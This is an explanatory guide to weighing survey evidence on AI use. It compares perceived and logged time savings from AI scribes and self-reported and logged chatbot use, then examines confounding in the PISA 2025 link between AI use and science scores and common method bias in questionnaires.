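As a group, the physicians were right that their documentation time had fallen. Logged time dropped from 22.2 to 17.3 minutes per scheduled clinic hour. But the physicians who perceived the largest savings were not reliably those whose logged time had fallen most. The odds ratio for a more favourable answer was 0.975 for each additional minute of change in logged time (95% confidence interval 0.94 to 1.01). A physician whose time fell by 5 minutes more than a colleague's therefore had about 1.13 times the odds of giving a more favourable answer (1/0.975⁵), with a 95% confidence interval of 0.95 to 1.36.

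Under the same model, a physician whose logged time didn't change has a 31% chance of saying that the scribe significantly decreased it. The chance is only 43% for a physician who saved 20 minutes per scheduled hour, nearly all the time an average physician had spent on notes. The study makes a close match between perception and logged time very unlikely, though it doesn't prove that the two are unrelated.

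Adler-Milstein and colleagues suggest that most savings were too small for physicians to judge well, and that their perceptions may match the logged time more closely when the change is large. They also suggest that a scribe reduces mental effort, because physicians no longer have to remember the whole conversation until they write it up, and this can feel like saving time. In UCSF's article on the study, Adler-Milstein says that physicians widely see scribes as valuable and that this helps their wellbeing, while the measurable savings go mainly to those who previously spent the most time on notes. This interpretation is reasonable, but the survey question in the analysis asked about time, so the study did not directly test the effect on wellbeing.

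The answer scale was also coarse. Only 10 physicians said the scribe increased their documentation time, too few to analyse, so the model included only the 242 who chose one of the other three options. One physician might use "somewhat" to mean two minutes an hour and another to mean ten.

The survey and the log also measured slightly different things. In the survey, physicians judged how the scribe affected their time, while the log recorded any change in their time, whatever the cause. If a physician's patients became more complicated that winter, the scribe could have saved five minutes an hour while the logged total stayed the same. The model adjusted for specialty but not for changes in each physician's workload.

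The 310 physicians were 18.7% of the estimated 1,658 who were eligible. They had chosen to adopt the scribe early, and many others joined after the study's cut-off date. Early adopters may have had unusually heavy documentation loads, or they may have been comfortable with technology and already quick at documentation. The researchers could not tell which way this affected the results. If enthusiasts were over-represented, nearly everyone would report saving time whatever the log showed, leaving little variation in their reports for logged time to explain.

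The fall of 4.9 minutes per hour also doesn't show how much time the scribe saved, because there was no comparison group. In a separate analysis of the weeks after adoption, each additional 10% of visits with the scribe was associated with 0.5 minutes less documentation per hour. Physicians used it for 59% of visits on average, which would correspond to about 2.9 minutes per hour. This isn't a firm estimate either, because physicians chose which visits to use it for. Randomised trials are a better guide to the size of the effect.

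### Minutes in the log, hours in the survey

*Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (Harvey, Morita and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-month pilot at a medical group in Hawaii. All 79 clinicians who completed the pilot answered surveys before and during it. The log results cover only the 45 high users, who used the scribe for at least 60% of their notes.

| Measure | Source | Before | During pilot |
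|---|---|---|---|
| Time in notes per day | Log, 45 high users | 66.2 minutes | 52.6 minutes |
| Time in the records system outside working hours, per scheduled day | Log, 45 high users | 27.5 minutes | 23.9 minutes |
| Report 8 or more hours a week in the records system outside clinic | Survey, 79 clinicians | 25 | 6 |
| Report 3 hours or less | Survey, 79 clinicians | 36 | 62 |
| How rushed they feel, from 0 to 20 | Survey, 79 clinicians | 14.6 | 6.1 |

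The high users spent 13.6 minutes less a day on notes, but the researchers say that most clinicians reported saving hours each week. They suggest that clinicians may have misjudged their time. The mismatch is larger than those two figures imply, because the 13.6 minutes a day, or 68 minutes over a five-day week, includes notes written during clinic, and the survey was about time outside it. The closest matching measure in the log fell by only 3.6 minutes a day, or 18 minutes a week, and that drop was not statistically significant.

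Clinicians may have overestimated how much they worked outside clinic before the pilot. Their survey answers imply an average of at least 3.4 hours a week, even if everyone worked the fewest hours their answer category allowed ((25 × 8 + 18 × 4)/79, where 18 is the number who reported 4 to 7 hours). The logged average for high users was 2.3 hours, assuming five scheduled days a week.

These figures describe different people, so they can't show how far any individual was wrong. The 34 lighter users may have worked longer evenings than the high users. But we would normally expect high users to save the most time, so leaving the lighter users out of the log analysis probably doesn't explain why the logged saving was so small.

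Different definitions might explain some of the gap between the surveys and the log. The log counted weekday work as outside working hours only before 7 a.m. or after 5.30 p.m. A clinician who finished clinic at 3.30 p.m. and then wrote notes for an hour could truthfully report an hour of work outside clinic, but the log would count none. If the scribe mainly removed this kind of work, both results could be right. The surveys were also not anonymous, and the clinicians had volunteered for the pilot, which may have encouraged favourable answers.

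Perceived burden fell much more than time did. Clinicians' ratings of how rushed they felt dropped by 58% and their ratings of mental demand by 46%, while high users' time in notes fell by 21%. Feeling less rushed is itself a benefit, but it does not create room for more appointments. Adler-Milstein and colleagues point out that asking physicians to see more patients when the time savings aren't real could cancel out the gain in wellbeing.

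Before they had the scribe, the Hawaiian clinicians at least described their workload. In *Ambient AI Scribe Technology and Perceived Documentation Efficiency Among Surgeons*, Luo, McKay and colleagues (2026) surveyed surgeons only once, three months after a scribe was introduced. The surgeons rated their earlier documentation from memory and then said what had changed, and 31 of the 40 users reported better efficiency. Someone who likes the tool may remember the time before it as worse than it was. Without earlier answers or logs, the study cannot distinguish a real improvement from a distorted memory.

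Reports of time saved also depend on which time people have in mind. In *Ambient scribe in general practice*, outside observers timed consultations and found that a scribe reduced documentation time by 42.7 seconds per consultation, but total consultation time did not change. A GP who says the scribe saves documentation time and a colleague who says it doesn't shorten consultations could both be right.

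### Chatbot surveys and chat histories

*Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use* (Voncken, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compared answers from 24 survey respondents with exported histories donated by 24 people. The groups were similar in sessions per day and minutes per session, but survey respondents reported about 2.5 more sessions a week (confidence interval 0 to 4).

The survey answers and the chat histories differed much more on how people used ChatGPT. The typical prompt was a short paragraph 54 percentage points more often in the survey than in the histories, and one short sentence 42 points less often. The median respondent named two kinds of task, while the median history contained four. Coding and translation were each around 40 points more common in the histories. Voncken suggests that people remember long, carefully written prompts and forget quick questions,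 and that they may not count a translation in the middle of a writing session as a separate task.

The result for prompt length is more convincing than the one for tasks, because software counts words more reliably than it identifies a prompt's purpose. In the thesis's validation sample, the software labelled 13 prompts as brainstorming, but only about 3 of them were. The prompt-length result is still somewhat uncertain, because Voncken classed anything up to 20 words as one short sentence, while a respondent might call two nine-word sentences a short paragraph.

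The agreement on frequency also does not show that individuals answered accurately, because Voncken did not link answers to histories. If one person had 10 sessions and reported 2, and another had 2 and reported 10, the two distributions would match perfectly. With only 24 people in each group, the comparison could also miss sizeable differences by chance.

In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) asked 52 people to rank eight ways of using AI for personal questions, such as having it make a decision or lay out options, and then compared their answers with their chat histories. Only 12 correctly named their most frequent kind of use. Random guessing would give six or seven correct answers.

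Having AI make a decision ranked first in the histories but third in the self-reports, while having it explain different perspectives without judging between them ranked second to last in the histories but second in the self-reports. People may have forgotten how often they asked AI what to do, or they may have preferred to see themselves as thinking things through.

Cheng and colleagues note that participants may also have understood the categories differently from how the language model applied them to their messages. In a test sample, the model's labels matched those of each of two human experts on a little under three-quarters of messages. Random mistakes would largely average out over the roughly 2,700 messages per person, but a bias towards one category would remain. After seeing the analysis, 92% of participants agreed that it reflected their use, which is somewhat reassuring, though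 people may easily accept a plausible chart about themselves.

*Could AI Leapfrog the Web?* (Björkegren, Choi and colleagues, 2025) studied teachers in Sierra Leone who had access to a chatbot through WhatsApp. In a survey, 77% said they consulted it for information about teaching, while the logs showed that 53% used it on at least one day in every 30 on average. The gap isn't evidence that a quarter of teachers exaggerated, because a teacher who consulted the chatbot every two months could truthfully say yes to the survey question and still fall below the monthly threshold.

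### What logs miss

Usage logs also have errors, so a survey answer that exceeds the log is not necessarily an exaggeration. Most logs cover only one product. Among the people who donated their ChatGPT histories to Sehgal and colleagues, 76.5% also used another AI service more than once a month. A student who spends two hours a week on ChatGPT and two on a rival service would correctly report four hours of AI use, but the ChatGPT log would record only two.

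Several people may also use one account. In the Sierra Leone survey, 40% of teachers had shared their phones so that colleagues could use the chatbot. The log then overstates the owner's use and does not list the colleagues as users.

Chat histories often leave out the user's purpose too. A teacher might ask about photosynthesis to plan a lesson or to help a child with homework. A chat history also doesn't show what people did with the answer. Sehgal and colleagues could see what ChatGPT had suggested, but not whether it ended up in the submission.

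Logs of working time depend on definitions as well. UCSF's measure of after-hours work starts 30 minutes after a physician's last appointment, while the Hawaiian measure starts at 5.30 p.m. on weekdays. A physician who finishes with the last patient at 3 p.m. and writes notes from 4 to 5 has done an hour of after-hours work by UCSF's definition but none by the Hawaiian one. Both logs measure activity in the records system, so they miss time a physician spends thinking about a note away from the screen.

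### How errors change an association

Researchers often use reported amounts to look for links with other things, such as whether doctors who spend longer on notes are more burnt out. Random errors in either measure usually make such a link look weaker. This is called attenuation. Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that reflects real differences between people, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a perfect measure. If the errors are unrelated to each other and to the true values,

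observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first measure × reliability of second measure)

Suppose the true correlation between weekly hours on notes and burnout is 0.30. If reported hours have a reliability of 0.5 and the burnout score has a reliability of 0.8, the observed correlation is 0.30 × √(0.5 × 0.8), or about 0.19. An 80% chance of detecting a correlation requires about 85 people if it is 0.30 and about 215 if it is 0.19, so a small survey may well miss a real link.

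Attenuation could also explain part of the UCSF result. The difference between two accurate measurements can be unreliable, because most of what distinguishes one physician from another is the same before and after and cancels out. If both periods have equal variation,

reliability of the change = (reliability of each period − correlation between periods) / (1 − correlation between periods)

Suppose logged time has a reliability of 0.9 in each period and the two periods correlate at 0.8. The change in logged time between them then has a reliability of (0.9 − 0.8)/(1 − 0.8), or 0.5. If the single survey question also has a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.20 between perceived and actual savings would appear as 0.10, which a study of 242 people would miss about two times in three. A true correlation of 0.50 would appear as 0.25, which the same study would almost certainly detect.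 These reliabilities are invented, but they suggest that measurement error could more easily have prevented the UCSF study from detecting a weak correlation than a strong one.

It is tempting to conclude that any association found in a survey must be even stronger in reality. That holds only if the errors are unrelated to the outcome. Burnt-out doctors may overestimate their hours because the work feels endless. If burnout itself is measured perfectly, *R* is the reliability of reported hours and *c* is the correlation between the error in those hours and burnout, then

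observed correlation = true correlation × √R + c × √(1 − R)

With *R* at 0.5, the results vary widely:

| True correlation between hours and burnout | Correlation between error and burnout (*c*) | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| 0.30 | −0.40 | −0.07 |

In the third row, burnt-out doctors spend no more time on their notes than other doctors, but the survey shows a clear link because they remember their hours differently. In the last row, they underestimate their hours, so a real link disappears or even appears slightly reversed. Logged hours avoid this problem because a doctor's mood doesn't affect the software's count.

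### Linking a survey to logs

The most useful comparison is between each person's answers and their own log, and it works best if researchers plan it before writing the questionnaire. Both sources should cover the same tool and period and use the same unit. Voncken recommends replacing "usually" with a count, for example by asking which tasks people have done at least five times in the last 30 days. The survey should also ask about other accounts, shared devices and purposes. People should answer before they see their own data, as they did in the study by Cheng and colleagues.

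Whoever runs the software can often link survey answers to usage records directly. Hospitals can match staff surveys to the records system. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, offered users a short survey inside ChatGPT and connected the answers to internal account identifiers. Outside researchers usually have to ask people to donate their usage histories.

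Linking survey answers to usage records reduces participants' privacy, and people who know that researchers can check their answers may refuse to take part or change what they say. Voncken avoided linking because even scrambled identifiers can reveal who someone is in a small sample. To limit the privacy risk, Cheng and colleagues used a tool that sent each history to a language model for labelling without storing the conversations. Participants received a file containing only labels, timestamps and totals, which they could inspect before deciding whether to share it.

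Researchers should report how many people they linked to usage records and how those people differ from the rest. Björkegren and colleagues matched 122 of the 166 teachers in their first survey to chatbot queries. Cheng and colleagues invited 139 people to donate data, and 52 completed the study. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that users of a companion chatbot who donated their chat histories were more likely to be single, had used it for longer and disclosed more about themselves than those who did not.

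If linking is impossible, respondents can check their own records before answering. The questionnaire in *Safety Nudges* (2026) tells them to look over the past month's chat history and then estimate how many messages they sent per day. This should reduce forgetting, although researchers can't check who looked.

A large survey doesn't need a log for everyone. Suppose 2,000 people report their weekly hours of chatbot use and researchers obtain complete logs for 200 of them. In this group, people report 5 hours on average but the logs show 3, and the best-fitting line is

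expected logged hours = 1 + 0.4 × reported hours

Someone who reports 10 hours would then count as 5 in the main analysis, and someone who reports 2 would count as 1.8. The correction assumes that the other 1,800 make the same kinds of error as the 200. Researchers should therefore ask a random sample of the 2,000 for logs instead of relying on volunteers, and try to persuade as many of that sample as possible to agree.

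## Judging a link between AI use and test scores or other outcomes

Many surveys compare the grades, workload or wellbeing of people who use AI with those of people who don't. One of the largest is the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), which the OECD runs every few years. In 2025, more than 760,000 15-year-olds in 91 countries and economies took its tests in science, mathematics and reading and answered questions about their schooling. The OECD published the results in September 2026.

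PISA avoids several problems that weaken smaller surveys. In *International launch of PISA 2025*, OECD secretary-general Cormann (2026) likens it to an opinion poll, with a carefully chosen sample in each country. The outcome is a test score, which students can't misremember or exaggerate. AI use is still self-reported, and a few countries missed at least one of PISA's sampling standards. Still, the hardest remaining question is why AI users and non-users score differently.

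### What PISA asked and found

Students reported how often they used AI chatbots to summarise a text they had to read, do preliminary research on a new topic, draft text for writing assignments and, more generally, "to help me learn". Answers ranged from "never or almost never" to "every day or almost every day". The OECD's *Student school life and beyond*, a chapter of the main report, reports that, across OECD countries, 14% never or almost never used AI for any of these purposes. About one in five used it almost daily.

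The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns*, a story from the news agency Bloomberg, reports that, after adjustment for socio-economic status, students who almost never used AI for drafting scored 509 in science and those who used it daily or almost daily scored 481, a gap of 28 points. The OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)* gives a broader comparison of non-users with all users.

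| Comparison, OECD average | Difference in science |
|---|---|
| Daily or almost daily users for drafting, compared with non-users | 28 points lower |
| All users for drafting, summarising or research, compared with non-users | About 20 points lower |
| Weekly users "to help me learn", compared with non-users | About the same |
| Daily users who regularly assess AI output in lessons, compared with other daily users | 13 points higher |

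In *PISA 2025*, Schleicher (2026), the OECD's director for education, equates 20 points with roughly a year of learning. On that scale, the daily users were about 1.4 years behind.

### Three causal diagrams

A causal diagram names the factors and draws an arrow for each direct influence. Drawn this way, the three explanations from the university example would all lead to lower scores among PISA's daily users:

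- **AI lowers scores.** AI use → science score. Students let a chatbot read and write for them, and learn less.
- **Prior attainment is a confounder.** AI use ← prior attainment → science score. Students with weaker earlier results use AI more, perhaps because they enjoy writing less, and would have scored lower anyway.
- **Weak students seek help.** AI use ← difficulty with schoolwork → science score. Students fall behind, turn to a chatbot and are still behind when they take the test.

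In PISA, reverse causation takes the form shown in the help-seeking diagram. A student's test score can't have influenced their AI use in the months before the test, but the weakness it measures may have existed for years. Earlier results would help rule out either alternative to an effect of AI, as in the university example, but PISA tests each student only once.

The explanations can also be true together. *Students are using AI in school and test scores are down* (Hong, 2026), an article in the business magazine Fortune, describes a feedback loop in which weak readers struggle to spot AI's mistakes and get less practice because AI reads for them. Some of the gap would then have existed before AI, and AI would have caused the rest.

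### How much a hidden difference can explain

Leaving out a confounder biases a comparison by an amount that depends on two things: how strongly the confounder affects the outcome, and how unevenly it is spread between the groups. This is omitted-variable bias. For PISA,

observed gap = effect of AI + b × d

Here *b* is how many points higher students with the same AI use score, on average, for each additional standard deviation of prior attainment, and *d* is the difference in prior attainment between daily users and non-users, in standard deviations.

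Suppose *b* is 80 points. PISA scores have a standard deviation of roughly 100, so this assumes that earlier results predict later ones well, as they usually do. If daily users started 0.35 standard deviations below non-users, the bias is 80 × (−0.35), or −28 points, which would produce the whole gap even if AI had no effect. A difference of 0.35 isn't extreme. If the average non-user had been at the 50th percentile in earlier tests, the average daily user would have been at about the 36th.

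| Prior attainment of daily users, compared with non-users | Gap from prior attainment | Effect of AI that would leave a 28-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 standard deviations higher | +8 | −36 |
| The same | 0 | −28 |
| 0.10 lower | −8 | −20 |
| 0.20 lower | −16 | −12 |
| 0.35 lower | −28 | 0 |
| 0.50 lower | −40 | +12 |

Treating the 28 points as the effect of AI assumes the second row, in which daily users and non-users started at the same level. PISA can't show which row is right. The top row could also be right, because daily users reported more curiosity than most other students, and curious students may have been doing well before chatbots arrived.

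### What adjusting for family background achieves

The OECD adjusted for one confounder, socio-economic status, by using regression to predict the science score for each frequency of AI use among students of the same status. Its index of socio-economic status combines parents' education, parents' jobs and home possessions. In the US version of the questionnaire, the National Center for Education Statistics' *PISA 2025 Questionnaire* (2023), students report details such as how many books, cars and bathrooms they have at home.

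This kind of adjustment can make a gap almost disappear. Students in schools that lacked digital resources scored 13 points lower in science than other students, but only 2 points lower once the OECD took socio-economic status into account. Most of the original gap reflected the socio-economic status of the students who attended those schools.

For AI, adjusting for family background should instead widen the gap in scores. Students who don't use AI for schoolwork tend to come from poorer homes, and frequent users from richer ones. Suppose family background alone would lead us to expect daily users to score 4 points higher than non-users. A raw gap of 24 points in favour of non-users would then become 28 after adjustment. Poverty is therefore unlikely to explain AI users' lower scores, which is a reason to take the gap seriously.

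But socio-economic status leaves most differences between students unexplained. The OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* attributes 12% of the variation in science scores within countries to it. If the standard deviation is 100 points among all students, it is √0.88 × 100, or about 94 points, among students with the same status. Daily users and non-users from similar homes could therefore easily have started at different levels. Because the 28 points are already adjusted for status, *d* in the formula above is a difference between students of similar background. Teenagers may also misreport their parents' jobs or the number of books at home, so the adjustment may not fully remove even the influence of family background.

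The result about assessing AI output is more fragile. Daily users who regularly did this in lessons scored 13 points higher than other daily users. Such lessons may make heavy AI use safer, but much of the difference could arise because the students who had them were better off and attended better schools. The OECD found that advantaged students had more of these lessons. Across all students, it found no average association between assessing AI output and science scores after accounting for the socio-economic profile of students and schools.

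### Adjusting for something AI has changed

Adjusting for everything in the questionnaire risks over-adjustment, which means adjusting for a consequence of AI use and so hiding part of its effect. Splitting the university's students by study time could do this if AI use changes how long they study.

PISA has no earlier test results, and its reading scores are an unreliable substitute for prior attainment because students took the reading test after they had begun using AI. If AI use lowered science scores by 20 points, 12 of them because students became worse readers and struggled with the written questions, comparing students with equal reading scores would show an effect of only 8 points. If AI had no effect and daily users had always been weaker readers, adjusting for reading would also shrink the gap, but correctly. A smaller gap after adjustment is therefore consistent with both explanations.

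Help-seeking raises a similar problem. Students who didn't use AI for particular tasks reported seeking help more than infrequent users did. This could be because reluctance to ask a teacher leads some students to use a chatbot, because having a chatbot makes students stop asking teachers, or both. Researchers should adjust for help-seeking if it is a confounder, as in the first case, but not if it is a consequence of AI use, as in the second.

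### Selecting students by a consequence

Selecting students for a study by something AI use affects, such as homework marks, can create a gap in test scores between users and non-users where none existed. Suppose that half of 1,000 students are strong and score 540 in a science test, while the other half are weak and score 440. Half of each group use AI, and it doesn't affect what they learn. All the strong students get good homework marks, but the weak students get them only if a chatbot does the work.

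| Average test score | AI users | Non-users | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All students | 490 | 490 | 0 |
| Students with good homework marks | 490 | 540 | −50 |

The users with good marks are 250 strong and 250 weak students, whereas all 250 non-users with good marks are strong. In a diagram, two arrows meet at the homework mark: AI use → homework mark ← ability. AI use and ability are unrelated among all students, but they become related when we look only at those with good marks. A survey of an honours class, or of students admitted on the strength of their coursework, could easily make this error. PISA doesn't choose students by their marks, so its main comparison avoids the error, but an analyst who then looked only at students in selective schools could introduce it.

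### Does more use go with lower scores?

A confounder can make scores fall steadily as AI use becomes more frequent, even though this pattern may make an effect of AI look more convincing. Epidemiologists call such a pattern a dose-response relationship, and it was part of the case that smoking causes lung cancer. If prior attainment is 0.1 standard deviations lower at each higher frequency of use, scores will fall by 8 points per step even if AI has no effect. A confounder could also explain the rise in cheating between monthly and daily users among US students.

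In PISA, scores don't fall steadily as AI use rises. For summarising and research, non-users did best. Among users, those who used AI between once a month and twice a week did better than both daily users and those who used it only once or twice a year. AI is unlikely to explain the yearly users' low scores, because a student who has a chatbot summarise two texts a year can't plausibly lose much science learning. It is much more likely that the scores reflect who these students are or how they fill in questionnaires. If selection can lower the yearly users' scores, it may also lower the daily users' scores, though not necessarily by the same amount.

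Careless answers could contribute to a gap in scores. As an invented example, suppose 5% of students tick one of the five frequency boxes at random, adding 1% of all students to each group, and score 100 points lower than the others. If 8% of students truthfully report daily use, the careless ones make up 1 in 9 of that group and lower its average by 11 points. If 30% truthfully report no use, the careless ones make up 1 in 31 and lower the average by 3. Careless answering alone would then produce a gap of 8 points between the two groups. It generally distorts the averages for rare answers more than those for common ones.

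The better results of moderate users don't prove that moderate use helps, either. The OECD writes that "moderate and intentional use" may be positively related to performance, but the PISA questionnaire covered how often and for what purposes students used AI, not how intentionally they used it. Weekly users also had some of the highest levels of intrinsic motivation to learn, so motivation may explain both their results and their moderate use.

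### How strong must a hidden factor be?

A sensitivity analysis doesn't remove confounding, but it shows how much would be needed to change the conclusion. The table of starting differences above is a simple one. A common alternative is the E-value, which uses a risk ratio, *RR*, the risk of an outcome in one group divided by the risk in the other:

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

In the hypothetical university survey, 30% of AI users and 20% of non-users failed the exam, so the risk ratio is 1.5 and the E-value is 1.5 + √0.75, or 2.4. An unmeasured factor linked equally strongly to AI use and to failure could explain the whole association only if its risk ratio with each were at least 2.4. Long paid hours exceeded 2.4 on both links. They were three times as common among AI users as among non-users (60% against 20%), and students who worked them were 2.7 times as likely to fail as other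 students (40% against 15%).

For a test score, researchers can convert the gap into an approximate risk ratio with exp(0.91 × gap in standard deviations). The 28-point gap in PISA is about 0.28 standard deviations, which gives a risk ratio of 1.29 and an E-value of 1.9. A factor could not explain the whole gap if its links to both AI use and low scores, beyond what socio-economic status already captures, were risk ratios below 1.9.

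Whether that is reassuring depends on the hidden factor. Having a part-time job, for instance, might well be too weakly related to science scores to explain the association. But prior attainment is among the best predictors of test scores, and when a factor's link to scores is much stronger than the E-value, its link to AI use can be weaker. A moderate difference in AI use between weak and strong students might therefore be enough. An E-value also doesn't show whether the hidden factor exists, so a paper that reports an E-value should name a candidate and give some evidence of how strong its links are.

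### Why countries differ

The averages combine countries with very different results. Schleicher reports that students who used AI for drafting fairly regularly or daily scored 29 points lower in Canada and 36 points lower in New Zealand. Both countries missed a sampling standard. In Thailand and Macao, weekly or daily users scored 24 and 21 points higher than their classmates.

The effect of AI may vary between countries, perhaps because teachers in Macao set tasks that make better use of it. The kind of student who uses it may also vary. If the keenest students in Thailand adopted chatbots first, while struggling students did so in New Zealand, frequent users would score higher than other students in Thailand and lower in New Zealand, even if AI had no effect in either country. It is less plausible that frequent use lowers scores by 28 points everywhere, because something else would then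 have to give frequent users in Thailand an advantage of about 50 points.

Comparing whole countries gives even weaker evidence. Countries where students use AI more tend to have lower average science scores, and differences in AI use account for 16% of the variation in scores between countries. But this comparison can't separate AI use from wealth, curricula and everything else that differs between school systems. Singapore and Korea score very highly and have large-scale digital learning policies, while Japan and Estonia also score highly with less AI use. The OECD suggests that lower-performing systems may have adopted AI faster to compensate for their difficulties.

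The OECD reasons the same way about mobile phones. Countries where more schools ban them tend to have lower science scores. The OECD suggests that countries with poor results may be more likely to introduce bans, and doesn't conclude that bans harm learning. The same explanation could apply to a link between chatbot use and low scores.

### From the OECD's wording to the headlines

The OECD writes in its chapter on AI use that the relationships "do not necessarily imply a negative impact" and may instead reflect "a complex mix of who adopts AI and how they use it". This is a fair description of the evidence. Schleicher is less cautious in the report's *Foreword*. After noting the lower scores of AI users, he writes that technology will undercut students' development where it "short-circuits the productive struggle of learning". PISA did not test this theory of learning, though it may well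 be true.

A higher average among non-users doesn't imply that higher-performing students "tend to be those who do not use" AI, but the text accompanying an OECD video states the finding that way. Only 14% of students avoid AI for all four purposes. Even if they were twice as likely as users to be top performers, they would make up only about a quarter of the top performers (0.28/1.14).

The Star's headline, that students who use AI "get worse test scores", describes the association correctly, though many readers will take it as a causal claim. The story also reports that weekly users of AI "to help me learn" outperformed everyone else, including non-users, while the OECD calls these weekly users and non-users similar. Both descriptions could be right if the weekly users' lead was very small. Hong goes further, writing that PISA found AI "has led to a decline" in skills and test scores, although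 the article later quotes the OECD's warning against that conclusion. The title in the page's metadata is "AI is hurting student test scores".

Some reports also confuse whether AI users scored lower than non-users in 2025 with whether AI explains why average scores have fallen over time. The Argentine newspaper La Nación raises the second question in a headline, *¿El uso de la IA explica los resultados de PISA?* (Himitian, 2026), but follows it with the lower scores of daily users, which concern the first. *New PISA report reveals decline in student performance amid chronic teacher shortage* (2026), from Education International, the global federation of teachers' unions, lists excessive AI use among the causes of stagnating or declining results. But reading scores were falling long before ChatGPT, and Schleicher notes that tests of primary school children foreshadowed most of the later falls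 in PISA.

Experts who commented on the results were mostly more careful. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Interpreting the results of the PISA 2025 report*, the educational technology researcher María del Mar Sánchez Vera argues that PISA can't establish whether AI causes poorer performance. The questions leave out what task the teacher set and how the student used the tool. Checking a model's output for errors under supervision and having a chatbot do the homework could both count as using AI.

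In the same collection, the sociologist Tatiana Íñiguez Berrozpe makes a weaker argument against blaming AI. She points out that reading scores in Spain fell by 33 points among better-off students and 15 among the most disadvantaged, and says that neither phones nor AI can explain this. But better-off students tend to use AI more often, so we would expect a larger fall among them if AI did harm reading. The larger fall doesn't prove that AI was responsible.

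### How seriously to take the 28 points

The timing makes it unlikely that AI caused the whole gap. The OECD's *Multidimensional student learning in PISA 2025* explains that scores reflect everything students have learned up to the age of 15. Chatbots had been widely available for less than three years when these students took the test. If 28 points equal 1.4 years of learning, even students who had used AI daily since the day ChatGPT came out would have had to miss about half of their normal progress in science over that time to fall that far behind.

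The trend in average science scores also suggests that AI use did not have a large harmful effect. If AI lowered its users' scores by 20 points and half of all students used it, the average would have dropped by 10 points. According to the OECD (2026), average science performance was stable between 2022 and 2025, as chatbots spread. Recovery from the pandemic or better teaching could have offset some of the harm, and an effect of a few points would be difficult to see in the average. Reading and mathematics scores did fall over those three years.

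There are still good reasons not to dismiss the association. It appears in large representative samples for three different tasks, and differences in social background seem to reduce it. It is also plausible that AI use lowers scores, since students who have a chatbot write their essays get less practice in organising what they know. An effect smaller than 28 points would still matter. If daily users started 0.2 standard deviations behind, the remaining 12 points would be more than half a year of learning.

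The result also makes it harder to argue that ordinary chatbot use already brings large gains. For daily drafting to raise science scores by 12 points, the students who did it would have had to start half a standard deviation behind non-users of similar background. That is possible, but it needs evidence just as much as the claim of harm does. Trials of AI tutors can test specific tools more directly, but a tutor designed for lessons may work very differently from a chatbot that drafts homework.

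The effect may also change as the tools change. Knill (2026), a mathematician at Harvard, thinks the results do not yet show AI's effect, because the systems of 2025 were much weaker than those of 2026 and the motivation to practise basic skills could still fall. A null effect in 2025 would not rule out a later effect.

Schleicher compares the spread of AI in schools to giving millions of children a new vaccine without clinical trials. This is a good argument for testing AI tools before schools adopt them widely, but it doesn't make the PISA gap an estimate of harm. Teachers can still use the association without knowing its cause. In most countries, a student who has a chatbot draft every assignment is more likely than average to be behind in science, so it is worth checking whether that student needs help.

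## Judging statistical models built on a single questionnaire

PISA compared students' reported AI use with their test scores. Many surveys in medicine and education have no such independent outcome. Researchers ask people in one sitting about their attitudes, their AI use and how well they work or think. They then fit a path model, which is a set of regression equations usually drawn as boxes joined by arrows.

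Karakaya Suzan, Gül and colleagues (2026), in *The Mediating and Moderating Roles of Innovation Climate*, surveyed 233 nurses in Türkiye, recruited mainly through WhatsApp groups and Instagram pages. In about 20 minutes, each nurse rated their attitude to AI, their creative confidence, their workplace's support for innovation and their own clinical competence. Nurses with a better opinion of AI tended to rate themselves as more competent, with a correlation of 0.65. That is a surprisingly strong link between an opinion about technology and the ability to care for patients, and nobody observed the nurses at work to check their ratings.

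### What acceptance models explain

Many of these surveys use a technology acceptance model, which explains why people intend to use a technology. The best known is the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT), which Venkatesh and colleagues published in 2003. It has four main ingredients:

- **Performance expectancy:** the belief that the technology will help people do their job better.
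- **Effort expectancy:** how easy they expect it to be to use.
- **Social influence:** whether people who matter to them think they should use it.
- **Facilitating conditions:** whether their organisation provides the necessary resources and support.

In the theory, the first three determine intention, while intention and facilitating conditions determine actual use.

In *Attitudes, perceptions, and factors influencing the adoption of artificial intelligence*, Alrashed and Alsaheil (2026) applied UTAUT to 521 Saudi health workers. With the other answers held constant, each extra point of performance expectancy was associated with 0.49 points more intention to use AI, on scales from 1 to 5. The figure was 0.22 for effort expectancy, 0.07 for facilitating conditions and 0.01 for social influence.

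People who expect a tool to help them naturally also intend to use it, and questions about the two can be so similar that a model linking them mostly shows that people answer consistently. The model in *Organizational Readiness, Perceived Usefulness, and Determinants of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Boruga, Bratu and colleagues, 2026) explained 83% of the variation in intention among 127 Romanian managers and marketing professionals. The intention scale had a reliability of 0.90, so about 10% of its variation was noise that no predictor should explain, and the model accounted for over nine-tenths of the rest. Human behaviour is rarely that predictable, and the researchers warn that the concepts may overlap.

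### How one questionnaire links unrelated answers

Common method bias is a false or inflated association that arises because both variables come from the same person's answers to the same questionnaire. Some people tend to agree with any statement they read. Others are in a good mood that day or want to seem both modern and capable.

Suppose 400 nurses rate their attitude to AI and their competence from 1 to 5. Their true attitude is 2 or 3 and their true competence is 3 or 4, with 100 nurses in each of the four combinations, so the two are unrelated. In each combination, 50 nurses tend to agree with statements, which raises their scores on both scales one point above the true values.

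| Attitude score | Nurses | Average competence score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 200 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 100 | 4.5 |

Suppose a shared tendency accounts for half of the variation in each of two scales, and nothing else connects them. The scores will correlate at 0.50, although the true correlation is zero. Whenever the tendency accounts for the same share of the variation in both scales and nothing else connects them, the false correlation equals that share.

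*Common Method Bias* (Podsakoff et al., 2024) summarises seven analyses of real questionnaires. On average, 24% of the variation in answers to single items came from the method of measurement and 41% from the intended concept. Most of the rest was random error. Averaging many items removes much of the random error, but it does not remove a tendency that affects every item equally. If one such tendency accounted for the whole 24%, two ten-item scales measuring unrelated concepts would correlate at about 0.35.

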